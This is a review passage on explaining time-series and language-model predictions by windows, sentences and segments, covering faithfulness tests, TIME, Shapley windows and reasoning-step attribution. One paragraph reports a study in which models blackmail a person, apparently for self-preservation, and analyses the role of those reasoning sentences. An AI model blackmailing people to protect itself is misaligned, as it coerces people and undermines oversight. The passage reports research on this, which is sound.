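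The other test, AUC Difference, replaces timesteps in order of importance with values from the average example of the class least like the prediction, and measures the area under the falling probability curve. It then starts from that average example, restores the original timesteps in the same order, and measures the area under the rising curve. The result is the second area minus the first, and the ideal is 1. The test ranks timesteps by absolute score, so it also replaces timesteps that count against the prediction, which InterpretTime ignores.

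For most combinations of data and classifier, changing the segmentation method made little or no difference. The results look more like a tie than the clear win for equal lengths that Papadeas and colleagues report, though equal lengths have the advantage of needing almost no computation. They think the methods tied partly because the other methods often produced very similar windows. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the boundaries are very different.

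### Uneven windows and the length correction

The Kepler data were the main exception. On these long sequences, binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation produced both very long and very short windows. With ResNet, these three methods did worse than the others when the explanation used a baseline of zeros and the test replaced values with random noise. They did better when the test used the overall average instead. The score of an uneven division can therefore depend on what the test substitutes for the removed values.

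sktime, a software library for time series, warns in its documentation that the information-gain method doesn't work very well on a single variable. The Kepler data have only one, which may explain some of the unevenness, but not why the other two methods had the same problem.

Both tests require a score for each timestep, so uneven windows also make it important how a window's score is divided among its timesteps. Suppose one window has 20 timesteps and a score of 0.30, and another has two timesteps and a score of 0.10. If every timestep receives its window's full score, the tests replace the long window first, and its timestep scores add up to 6.0 instead of 0.30. Dividing each window's score by its length gives 0.015 and 0.05 per timestep, so the tests replace the short window first, and the timestep scores in each window add up to that window's score.

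Papadeas and colleagues found that this correction improved results in most cases. The gains were largest on the Kepler and eye-movement data, where the windows were most unequal, and results were practically unchanged when the windows were equal. Mujkanovic and colleagues had already used the correction, as had WindowSHAP, although Papadeas and colleagues present it as new.

Part of the improvement arises because the tests replace a set number of timesteps at a time, so explanations score better when they rank windows by effect per timestep. The undivided score of 0.30 is still the right one for a doctor who wants to know which period contributed most to a prediction. It makes sense to report both the divided and undivided scores, along with the window's length.

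### Where the two tests disagreed

The tests disagreed in a few cases, mostly about the baseline input rather than the boundaries. For MiniRocket on GunPoint, AUC Difference favored the average of the training examples for every segmentation method, while InterpretTime favored zeros. Papadeas and colleagues traced this to InterpretTime's assumption that accuracy keeps falling as more of the input is corrupted. With the average baseline, accuracy instead dipped slightly and then rose again.

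For MiniRocket on the military press data, the average baseline again did best by AUC Difference, but the best baseline by InterpretTime depended on the kind of replacement. For ResNet on the Kepler data, AUC Difference was nearly equal for most segmentation methods, while the F-score varied much more. Greedy Gaussian and NNSegment were slightly ahead on AUC Difference when the baseline was zeros.

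InterpretTime was designed for models trained with added noise. The study left out the noise because it made the non-neural classifiers less accurate, and Papadeas and colleagues suspect that this omission made the results inconsistent. The Kepler result is therefore weak evidence for or against uneven windows.

### The number of windows

Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of windows matters more than the method of placing them. This is plausible, but their reported results compare methods, baselines and tests, not different numbers of windows. In a thesis, Skandali tests the effect of window size more directly by applying TSHAP with four window lengths. The test, taken from the TSHAP paper, replaces the top 10% of timesteps with zeros, and a higher score is better.

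| Data | 1% of the sequence | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.024 | 0.269 | 0.339 | 0.225 |
| ECG200 | 0.121 | 0.153 | 0.114 | 0.094 |
| Chinatown | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.179 | −0.018 |
| GunPoint, male versus female | 0.277 | 0.231 | 0.178 | 0.026 |
| Strawberry | 0.046 | 0.298 | 0.345 | 0.423 |

No single length works well everywhere. The longest windows were the best choice for Strawberry and the worst for three of the other data sets. (Chinatown's sequences are so short that the first three settings all gave windows of two timesteps.)

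Skandali also varied the number of change points in LIMESegment. In two examples, different numbers of change points gave top windows with no timesteps in common. On ECG200, going from two change points to ten lowered faithfulness from 0.312 to 0.016. Much of that drop may come from the test, which reverses only the top window. More change points mean shorter windows, and reversing a short window changes less of the input. With 15 change points, the 24 timesteps of Chinatown form 16 windows, so many windows must contain a single timestep, which reversal can't change. The TSHAP results are better evidence because those tests replace the same number of timesteps whatever the window length.

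### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies by Tran and colleagues and by Papadeas and colleagues mostly measure different things, though the first seems to show that choosing boundaries carefully helps a great deal and the second that it hardly helps at all. Papadeas and colleagues changed the boundaries and kept the scoring method the same, but tested no method that uses the model. Tran and colleagues changed both the boundaries and the scoring method, using LIME to score equal-length windows and Integrated Gradients to score merged ones.

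Tran and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these effects. Keeping NNSegment's windows but replacing LIME with Integrated Gradients improved faithfulness on 11 of 12 data sets, so the scoring method explains part of the lead. With three windows, LIMESegment can create only eight different altered inputs. On the Chinatown data set, these sometimes all fell into one class, which made every score zero.

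Replacing NNSegment's windows with ones merged using only the discrimination gain improved faithfulness on only six of the 12 data sets, though it improved robustness on 11. The faithfulness result agrees with Papadeas and colleagues' finding that boundaries based on the data alone make little difference. Adding the faithfulness gain then improved faithfulness on all 12 data sets.

But the last improvement is partly built into the method, because the faithfulness gain and the final test both measure how far the probability falls when the top window is reversed. The algorithm starts with equal windows and rejects any merge that lowers this score, so the final windows can't score worse than the equal ones. The test can also miss a window whose average the model uses, because reversing the values, like shuffling them, leaves the average unchanged.

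No one has yet compared merged windows with equal ones using the same number of windows, Integrated Gradients for both, and a test not used in the merging. The result may depend on which features a window contains, since Kim and Park found on the electricity transformer data that boundaries at change points helped only when related features were grouped. Until someone makes this comparison, equal lengths are a sensible default, and boundaries chosen with the model are promising but unproven.

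### Checking a conclusion against other boundaries

A user can test most conclusions by recalculating the explanation with different boundaries. The first step is to repeat the calculation with the same boundaries, because sampled Shapley values vary from run to run. If heart rate scores between 0.18 and 0.22 in ten identical runs, a score of 0.19 after moving a boundary could be sampling variation, but a score of 0.10 suggests that the move changed the result.

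The next check is to shift all the boundaries by half a window. In the example at the start of this section, this raises the top heart rate score from 0.10 to 0.20 and puts heart rate ahead of glucose, so the original ranking depended on where the boundaries fell. A further check is to halve and double the number of windows. A finding such as "heart rate in the middle of the stay raised the risk" may hold under all of these changes even when the exact hours differ.

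Sliding a window along one hour at a time can also locate a short event. Only the eight-hour windows that start between hours 19 and 23 contain the whole spell and score 0.20. They all share hours 23 to 26, which are the hours of the spell. This works if there is a single event shorter than the window and a window must contain all of it to get the top score. If any three of the four high hours were enough, the top-scoring windows would start between hours 18 and 24 and share only hours 24 and 25, so the spell would look shorter than it was.

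## Checking whether a window explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation can be wrong about the model even if it stays the same under every choice of boundaries. Checking its faithfulness requires an independent way to find out what the model uses. Sood and Craven tested TIME on artificial models with known windows and retrained the intensive care network on the windows that TIME selected. Most other studies remove the highest-scoring data and measure the effect on the original model.

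### Artificial models with known windows

Sood and Craven generated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 examples, 10 features and 20 timesteps, and wrote a model for each. Every feature had a single window at a random position. A formula reduced the values in the window to one number, such as their maximum or average, and the target depended on a weighted sum of these numbers for five relevant features. The model calculated the same sum but also gave a little weight to the other five features, which lowered its accuracy to 90%. Because the models were formulas and not trained networks, Sood and Craven knew exactly which timesteps they used.

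The table compares TIME with SAGE and with PERM, which swaps single timesteps between examples. PERM-f is PERM with a significance test, which probably used too few permutations. Power is the share of relevant features a method found. The correct number of windows is five.

| Method | Power | False discovery rate | Windows | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 93.0% | 3.7% | 4.87 | 371 seconds |
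| SAGE | 80.6% | 19.4% | 11.05 | 15,384 seconds |
| PERM | 83.6% | 16.4% | 9.28 | 1,478 seconds |
| PERM-f | 32.6% | 2.4% | 2.71 | 1,478 seconds |

TIME did best even though Sood and Craven gave SAGE and PERM the correct number of features to report, while TIME had to work out the number from its significance tests. Because SAGE and PERM reported exactly that many features, each relevant feature they missed meant reporting an irrelevant one, so their false discovery rates are 100% minus their power.

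The window counts are less informative. TIME never reports more than one window per feature, which Sood and Craven acknowledge is an advantage in this comparison. The data also had one unbroken window per relevant feature, which matches TIME's assumption. The experiment therefore shows that TIME can find such windows, but not how it performs on a model that uses two separate periods of the same feature.

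Part of TIME's lead over PERM may come from how Sood and Craven ranked features for the other methods. They averaged each feature's nonzero timestep scores, which penalizes long windows. For example, a relevant feature with ten timesteps that score 0.02 each averages 0.02, so it ranks below an irrelevant feature with one timestep that scores 0.03 by chance. Summing the scores would rank the relevant feature higher, at 0.20 against 0.03.

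The comparison also puts methods that score the model's output at a disadvantage. The models responded slightly to the five "irrelevant" features, so a method that correctly reported this response would get a lower score. LIME found 71.0% of the relevant features, and replacing values with zeros found 67.6%.

TIME missed 7% of the relevant features, but these misses may not matter much. Sood and Craven drew the features' weights at random between −1 and 1, so about 7% of the relevant features had a weight between −0.07 and 0.07 and barely affected the target.

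TIME was about four times as fast as PERM, mostly because it scores fewer parts of the input. SAGE-m, a shortcut version of SAGE that fills in average values, was faster than TIME, taking 128 seconds, and had a power of 75.8%. In a larger version of the test with 30 features, ten of them relevant, TIME's power was 91.4%, PERM's 83.0% and SAGE's 79.9%. SAGE took a median of 49 hours per model, compared with 47 minutes for TIME, and didn't finish within 72 hours for 14 of the 100 models.

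### More examples, and the order inside windows

In another experiment, Sood and Craven repeatedly doubled the number of examples available to TIME. The data had 50 timesteps and 30 features, ten of them relevant, and they averaged the results over 100 models for each number of examples. Power rose with the number of examples for both features and timesteps, and the average false discovery rate stayed within the 10% limit.

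TIME also detected order well with the largest number of examples, but it had lower power for order inside a window than across the whole sequence. Sood and Craven say this is because order inside a window is harder to detect and because TIME never runs the order test on relevant features it has already missed. Very short windows probably contributed too, since 50 shuffles of two or three timesteps can rarely produce a significant result. When TIME reports no effect of order in a hospital window, it may well have missed one.

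### Retraining the hospital network on the selected windows

Nobody knows the correct windows for the intensive care network, so Sood and Craven tested whether TIME's windows were enough to predict deaths. TIME had found 31 of the 76 features important, so they removed the other 45, set every value outside the 31 windows to zero, retrained the network and measured its AUC on 3,236 held-out ICU stays. They did the same for other explanation methods, including CXPlain, which trains a second model to estimate importance. They allowed each method as many features and timesteps as TIME had selected.

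| Data used for training | AUC | Separate windows |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.838 | – |
| Chosen by SAGE-m | 0.840 | 101 |
| Chosen by PERM | 0.837 | 225 |
| Chosen by TIME | 0.835 | 31 |
| Chosen by CXPlain | 0.834 | 85 |
| Chosen by replacing values with zeros | 0.818 | 61 |
| Chosen at random, average of 20 runs | 0.801 | 31 |
| Chosen by LIME | 0.784 | 38 |

The top four methods are too close to rank. With roughly 400 deaths in the test set, a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.013. Testing the networks on the same patients makes comparisons more precise, but not enough to separate 0.835 from 0.840. The clear difference is in the number of windows, as TIME's 31 windows gave about the same accuracy as PERM's 225 scattered pieces.

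The random choices did surprisingly well, so even a good explanation could beat them by only a small margin. Hospital measurements overlap so much that 31 random features and windows lost only 0.037 AUC. TIME's result is a little over two standard deviations above the random average.

This test shows that the selected data are informative, but not that the original network used them. Suppose the network relies on the total coma score, but an explanation wrongly selects the separate scores for eye, verbal and motor responses. A network retrained on those three scores can add them up and predict just as well, so the wrong explanation passes the test.

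In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) raise the same objection to ROAR, a test that removes the important data instead of keeping them and then retrains the model. They argue that a network trained on altered data need not resemble the original one. ROAR can therefore reject a correct explanation, because the new network can make up for the lost data.

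A more direct test would keep the original network and simultaneously replace everything outside the 31 windows with other patients' values. If the error hardly rose, the windows would contain nearly all the information this network needs. TIME's search checks each stretch outside the windows separately, so it can't rule out that many small effects add up to a large one.

### Removal tests since 2020

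Removing data without retraining keeps the original model, but it can produce inputs unlike any in its training data. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* by using artificial data. Each data set had 50 features over 50 timesteps, with background values from one of seven random processes, such as plain noise or a noisy wave. Within a box of certain features and timesteps, they added a constant for one class and subtracted it for the other. They could then replace high-scoring values with new ones from the same process, and also check how much of the box an explanation had highlighted.

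The explanation methods performed poorly. They often found the right timesteps but then highlighted nearly every feature there. For LSTMs, the kind of network in the running example, removing the highest-scoring values lowered accuracy no more clearly than removing random ones. The two kinds of check also gave conflicting results. The methods whose top-scoring values caused the steepest fall in accuracy when removed were usually among the worst at finding the box.

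Ismail and colleagues proposed the two-step scoring that WinTSR later adapted to forecasting. For a convolutional network, the scoring raised a simple gradient method's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the box moved.

Turbé and colleagues question whether the box is the right answer. A network may need only part of it, or may use information outside it, and an explanation that correctly reported this would lose points. A network can also solve the task from an average, without learning anything about time. (Sood and Craven's formulas avoid the first problem, because they fix what the model uses.)

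Turbé and colleagues' alternative is InterpretTime, the removal test that Papadeas and colleagues used to compare segmentations. It corrupts part of every training batch at random, so that the network has already trained on corrupted inputs when the test removes data. Turbé and colleagues also created artificial data that require the network to learn patterns over time and combine at least two features. However, a hospital already using a network would have to retrain it with this corruption, and the new network might rely on different hours from the original.

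More recent results for single timesteps are better in some fields. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tested explanation methods on models that recommend videos or films from a user's history. On its faithfulness measure, where −1 is best, Integrated Gradients scored below −0.9 for two standard models on every data set. A method that traces attention scored +0.93 for another model, so its ranking was nearly backwards. Single events may work well in this field because each one is a separate choice, whereas an hourly heart rate may repeat the previous hour's value.

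### Window scores in tests of single timesteps

Most removal tests rank single timesteps, so a window's score first has to be spread over the timesteps in it. This can make window explanations look better or worse than they are.

Suppose a patient has eight hourly readings, and high readings in hours 5 to 8 raise the predicted risk by 0.30. A window method gives hours 1 to 4 a score of zero and hours 5 to 8 a score of 0.30, or 0.075 per hour. A single-hour method scores each hour by removing only that hour. The table shows the average fall in risk when a test removes the top-ranked hours, breaking ties at random.

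| What the model needs | Hours removed | Fall with single-hour ranking | Fall with window ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high reading at hour 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| A high reading at hour 5 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| At least one high reading in hours 5–8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one high reading in hours 5–8 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.30 |

If the model uses only hour 5, the window's total is correct, but spreading it evenly across the window hides which hour matters, so the test penalizes the window when it removes a single hour. If any one of the four high readings in hours 5 to 8 is enough, removing a single hour changes nothing. All eight hours then score zero and their ranking is random, with only a one in 70 chance that hours 5 to 8 are the top four.

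The window does better in the last row because its hours are removed together, not because they are reported together. Single-hour Shapley values also account for joint removal, so they would also be 0.075 for each of the four hours, and ranking the hours by these values would do as well as the window's ranking.

One can also convert scores in the other direction by adding up the single-hour scores in each window and then removing whole windows. The two methods then tie in the hour 5 example. The choice of scale had a large effect in Kim and Park's artificial data, where they measured how much the regions each method found overlapped with the true ones. The average overlap was 0.080 for KernelSHAP and 0.085 for WindowSHAP when measured in single readings, but 0.293 and 0.115 when measured in whole players (groups of features over a stretch of time).

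The way a score is spread over timesteps also matters. Menadjiev and colleagues kept GRAIL's region scores fixed and changed only how they were spread. In the table, overlap is the area under the precision-recall curve for the region that cardiologists consider relevant, and a hit means that the highest-scoring timestep lies inside that region. The results come from heartbeat recordings, with only eight examples for each of five tasks.

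| How the score is spread | Overlap, regions given | Hits, regions given | Overlap, regions found | Hits, regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.688 | 63.7% | 0.379 | 58.8% |
| By the effect of removing one timestep | 0.406 | 62.5% | 0.280 | 56.2% |
| By the effect of removing six neighboring timesteps | 0.504 | 65.0% | 0.363 | 67.5% |

Spreading the score evenly gave the best overlap when GRAIL received the correct regions, because it covers the whole region. When GRAIL found the regions itself, concentrating the score on sensitive timesteps gave more hits and almost the same overlap. The spreading rule can also change which method scores higher. In one comparison, TimeSHAP's overlap was 0.554 and GRAIL's best was 0.519, but GRAIL took the lead after Menadjiev and colleagues changed its spreading rule.

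### When finding the right window doesn't help

An explanation can do badly in a removal test even if it finds exactly the right timesteps. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, hid one continuous pattern at a random position in 150 timesteps of noise. The classes differed in the size of the pattern in four of their eight data sets, and in its length (30 or 60 timesteps) in the other four. They explained two kinds of convolutional network with three single-timestep methods.

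For each example, they removed as many timesteps as the pattern contained, one at a time, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring. If an explanation is good, the predicted probability should fall more when the highest-scoring timesteps are removed first. They also measured how well the scores matched the pattern's true position. The two measures correlated only weakly and often differed on which class had the better explanations.

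One likely cause is that a network can treat one class as the default. If it detects a long pattern and otherwise predicts the short-pattern class, removing the short pattern leaves noise, and the prediction may stay the same even though the explanation marked the right place.

The hospital network could behave the same way. Removing readings from a patient with a low predicted risk may leave the risk low whether or not the explanation is faithful. Only about 13% of the stays ended in death, so an average over all patients would mostly reflect survivors. It would be better to report removal results separately for high-risk and low-risk predictions.

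### Windows against single timesteps in recent comparisons

Two benchmarks from 2026 test methods that score windows and methods that score single timesteps on the same models and examples, and neither shows that windows are always more faithful. Menadjiev and colleagues scored all methods on a common set of regions. They compared Dynamic WindowSHAP with two single-timestep methods, Integrated Gradients and Dynamask, on six data sets. Dynamic WindowSHAP beat Integrated Gradients on four data sets, both with generated replacements for the removed data and with simpler ones. It beat Dynamask on four data sets with generated replacements and on all six with simpler ones.

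Kim and Park instead divided each score evenly among the readings it covered and removed the same number of readings for each method. In their deletion tests, TimeSHAP, which mostly scores single timesteps, beat WindowSHAP on three of four data sets. TSHAP, which uses sliding windows, beat TimeSHAP on three of four. The details of a window method therefore seem to matter at least as much as the use of windows.

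Windows had a clearer advantage in stability. Kim and Park explained one example from each data set ten times, changing only the set of examples that supplied the baseline input. KernelSHAP's scores changed the most, while those of WindowSHAP, TSHAP and GroupSegment-SHAP stayed relatively similar across runs. Windows are therefore more dependable when the choice of baseline is uncertain, although a stable explanation can still be wrong.

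*Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) found that grouping events into meaningful segments made explanations somewhat less faithful on BPIC17, a log of loan applications, because scores for single events can pick out exactly the events that matter most. But removing a single unimportant event could disturb its relationship with its neighbors and change the prediction unexpectedly. Removing whole segments avoided this and separated the important parts of an application from the unimportant ones more cleanly.

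All these comparisons mix the choice of unit with other differences between methods. A fairer test for the hospital network would calculate Shapley values for single hours and for windows, using the same baseline and enough model runs for both sets of values to stabilize. It would then remove equal numbers of readings, and separately remove whole windows, so that the result didn't depend on one scale alone.

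*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* proposes a stricter standard, "DAG-faithfulness", that no list of importance scores can meet, whether the scores are for timesteps or windows. The name comes from directed acyclic graphs, which are diagrams of which variables influence which others. By this standard, reporting that heart rate and blood pressure both matter in the last 12 hours would not be enough, because the scores don't show how the two are connected. This is a reasonable demand for someone who wants to reconstruct how a model works, but an accurate window score is still useful to a hospital that only needs to know which readings the model depends on.

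## Spans, sentences and word order in language models

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. A token corresponds to a timestep, and a window is a phrase, a sentence or a longer passage. As with the hospital network, researchers have asked which stretch of input affects the prediction and whether the order of tokens within it matters. Unlike the hospital records, texts don't share a timeline, so studies usually locate a window by its distance from the word being predicted.

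### How far back an LSTM used words and their order

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, studied an LSTM, the same kind of network as in the running example. They trained it on normal text from newspaper articles or Wikipedia and altered the text only when testing it.

To find how far back content mattered, they dropped everything before the last $n$ tokens. Perplexity was only about 1% higher with the last 150 tokens of a newspaper text, or the last 250 of a Wikipedia text, than with the full context. To test order, they shuffled 20 neighboring tokens, about a sentence, at different distances from the predicted word. The shuffle mattered a great deal within the last 20 tokens and far less beyond them. They also shuffled all the tokens between a chosen distance and 300 tokens back. When that distance was 50 tokens or more, the shuffle had almost no effect.

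Replacing the same distant words with a random passage did raise the error. Together, the two results mean that the LSTM used distant words but not their order. TIME uses the same pair of tests.

Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that sentence order matters for the latest two or three sentences. But shuffling tokens 30 to 300 also brings distant words closer, so some of the effect between 20 and 50 tokens may come from having different words nearby. Shuffling a patient's whole heart rate record has the same problem.

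The averages also combine predictions that required very different amounts of context. Predicting rare words required more than 200 tokens, while predicting determiners such as "the" required only about 10, so a single window for the whole model would describe neither case well.

### Retraining on altered text

A model may do badly on shuffled text simply because it has never seen any. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, therefore trained a new transformer for each kind of alteration, using 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each model received 512 altered tokens followed by normal text. They measured how much of the benefit of those 512 tokens the alteration removed:

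$$\text{share lost}=\frac{L_{\text{altered}}-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{full}}}.$$

$L$ is the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, for models trained with the altered tokens, with the original tokens, or without them.

| Change to the 512 tokens | Share lost, next 256 tokens | Share lost, following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
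| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with earlier text from the same source | 55% | 69% |

At the longer distance, shuffling whole sentences removed only 14% of the benefit, while shuffling the words within each sentence removed 55%. This is a good reason to treat a sentence as a unit. (The paper's abstract puts the loss from shuffling within sentences, and from keeping only nouns, below 15%. The detailed results are higher in some cases, including 20% for nouns at the shorter distance.)

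The 84% reduction is a large share of a small benefit, so it need not contradict the finding that distant order hardly matters. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, or about 0.04 in the model's loss. Removing 84% of that benefit would raise the loss by 0.034, which is easy to miss next to the effect of nearby words. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) shuffled the text given to already trained transformers and, like the LSTM study, found minimal effects beyond 50 tokens.

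As with the hospital network, retraining shows what is useful for the task, not what an existing model relies on. When O'Connor and Andreas altered the text only at test time, deleting certain words hurt predictions, even though models retrained without those words had predicted well.

### Word order in newer models

Newer models seem to benefit from order over much longer distances. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more and more of the preceding text, either intact or with all its words shuffled. Intact text's extra benefit per token fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the distance in tokens. It was still measurable at nearly 1,000 tokens in ten collections of text from six language families.

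An effect that declines as $1/d$ has no natural cutoff. Tokens 10 to 100 back contribute as much in total as tokens 100 to 1,000 back, because the farther range has ten times as many tokens, each with about a tenth of the effect. Choosing a single window edge, as TIME does, would therefore make little sense.

However, this measure doesn't isolate the order of the distant words. The shuffled version scrambles the nearby words too, and lengthening the shuffled text moves distant words close to the predicted one. A model might use distant words only as a guide to the topic, but benefit from them only when the nearby text is in order. Keeping the latest 50 tokens intact and shuffling only the rest, as in the LSTM study, would directly test whether the order of the distant words matters.

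Order can also affect performance on practical tasks. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling parts of a prompt changed the results of both models it tested, and that shuffling generally affected longer inputs more.

### Scoring sentences of written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so part of their input is text they wrote themselves. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) scored this reasoning sentence by sentence. They argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and often match the steps of an argument, while paragraphs are more likely to mix several steps. Scoring by sentence also takes less computation than scoring by token. The reasoning averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so testing every token would take about 29 times as many runs.

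To score a sentence, they:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue to an answer 100 times.
2. Let the model continue another 100 times from just after the sentence.
3. Discard continuations from step 1 that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, as judged by a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.
4. Measure how much the two sets of final answers differ.

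In symbols, the score of sentence $S_i$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big],$$

where $A$ is the answer with the sentence kept, $A'$ is the answer after a replacement $T_i$, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from".

Suppose the model answers correctly 80% of the time with the sentence. Without it, 40 of the 100 continuations restate the same idea and also reach the correct answer 80% of the time, while the other 60 reach it 25% of the time. The average success rate without the sentence is 47%, which gives a score of 0.27 if all wrong answers are the same. Discarding the restatements lowers that rate to 25% and raises the score to 0.70.

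Bogdan and colleagues applied this to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten math problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. An older test, which forces the model to answer immediately after each sentence, ranked calculations highest. A calculation can change the model's current answer even if an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost certain.

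In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, but the model began with the plausible answer of 20, and its expected accuracy fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12. Accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

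Two further methods used attention inside the model. One measured how much attention each sentence received from later sentences, and the other blocked that attention and measured the effect on later text. Their results correlated modestly with the resampling results, at 0.22 and 0.20, which is too weak for one method to replace another.

### Replications and criticism

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found the same pattern among types of sentence. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied their attention method to a 7-billion-parameter model and again found that many influential sentences were about planning or self-reflection. But the original study and its repeat used the same ten problems, and 100 continuations still leave a lot of noise in the measured success rates. If a sentence has no effect and the model is right half the time,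 the two rates will differ by more than 14 percentage points for about one sentence in 22.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, criticize the score itself. It doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model toward its final answer or away from it, and it can rise when probability merely moves between irrelevant answers. It also becomes unreliable when few continuations differ in meaning from the original. They propose the change in the probability of reaching the same final answer:

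$$A(s,a)=\Pr(\text{same answer}\mid s,a)-\Pr(\text{same answer}\mid s),$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next step. To reduce noise, they look for lasting jumps in this probability with PELT, the change-point method described earlier.

One study tested Qwen3 models on 180 math problems, with ten responses per problem and 50 continuations from each step. For the smallest model with "thinking" mode off, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set changed the probability by more than 0.1. In correct responses, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were the most likely to cause such a change, which broadly fits the earlier findings. With thinking mode on, however, calculations were also among the most influential steps. The low importance of calculations may therefore depend on the model or on how one measures importance.

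*Forking Fast* (2026) also pools neighboring positions between change points. It reports that this makes resampling about four times as efficient without losing accuracy in finding the points where the likely answer changes.

### Steps that return after removal

Resampling is similar to the conditional swaps described earlier, because the replacement has to be plausible given the text so far. It also has the same weakness, in that a step the model would almost always write scores near zero even if the answer logically depends on it. Du and colleagues accept this because their score measures what a step adds to the model's expected behavior.

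A deleted idea can also return later in the text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea stayed absent, and called the number of attempts its "resilience". They then compared answers only with continuations in which the idea never reappeared. This is similar to swapping all copies of a repeated heart rate reading at once.

They tried this in a scenario where models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to protect themselves. Across four models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and doing so barely affected the decision, with scores of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. This suggests that the self-preservation sentences were mostly justifications, though a motive could still affect a model without appearing in its text.

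Macar and colleagues also compared handwritten insertions with sentences the model itself could have written at that point. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect, while some sentences resampled from the model eliminated it. The unnatural text made scores too low because the model often ignored or overrode it, whereas unrealistic hospital records can make scores much too high.

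*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) changes the model's parameters, rather than the text, to disrupt the computation behind a step. It then measures the change in confidence in the answer.

### Deleting and reordering steps

Other tests edit finished reasoning and then ask the model for an answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deletes steps, partly because substituting many at once is difficult. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly changes the numbers in a step and calls the step "decorative" if this has minimal effect on the answer.

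In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of finished reasoning and made the model answer immediately. The table shows accuracy before and after the shuffle.

| Task | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 78.0% → 78.0% | 91.3% → 90.9% | 88.7% → 89.7% |
| Programming | 55.9% → 46.3% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 63.5% → 61.0% |
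| Graduate-level science | 58.1% → 55.6% | 71.2% → 71.2% | 78.8% → 78.8% |

The abstract reports a loss of less than half a percentage point. That matches the math results, but two models lost about 7 and 10 points on programming. A program must carry out its steps in a particular order, whereas a math answer is a single number that often already appears in the reasoning.

In a further experiment with GPT-OSS-120B on the math problems, Chen and colleagues hid the correct answer wherever it appeared, hid all letters so that only numbers and symbols remained, or did both.

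| What they hid | Accuracy, lines in order | Accuracy, lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| The answer | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| All letters | 96.0% | 90.6% |
| The answer and all letters | 68.1% | 51.8% |

Hiding the answer lowered performance by 18 points, so the model was often just copying it. Order mattered much more when both the answer and the words were missing, probably because phrases such as "thus b+7 can be 28 or 56" let the model infer how the lines fit together. A shuffling test can therefore fail to detect that a model uses order when the text contains the same information in another form.

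These tests also concern only how a model reads reasoning it has already written in order, so they don't show that it could have written the steps in any order. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) found a similar tolerance when it used a model's confidence to choose among several answers. Shuffling the sentences barely changed how often the choice was correct.

### Attributing an answer to passages of the prompt

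A user may also want to know which part of a document led to an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the approach of LIME to the sentences of the document. They delete random sets of sentences and fit a linear model to the probability of the original response:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i .$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, $p(v)$ is the probability of the original response, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which works because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 altered versions were enough for a document of 98 sentences, while deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98 versions.

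Random deletion also splits the credit between two sentences that state the same fact, much as Shapley values do for duplicate hours. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns how to use the language model's attention instead of fitting a new linear model for every example.

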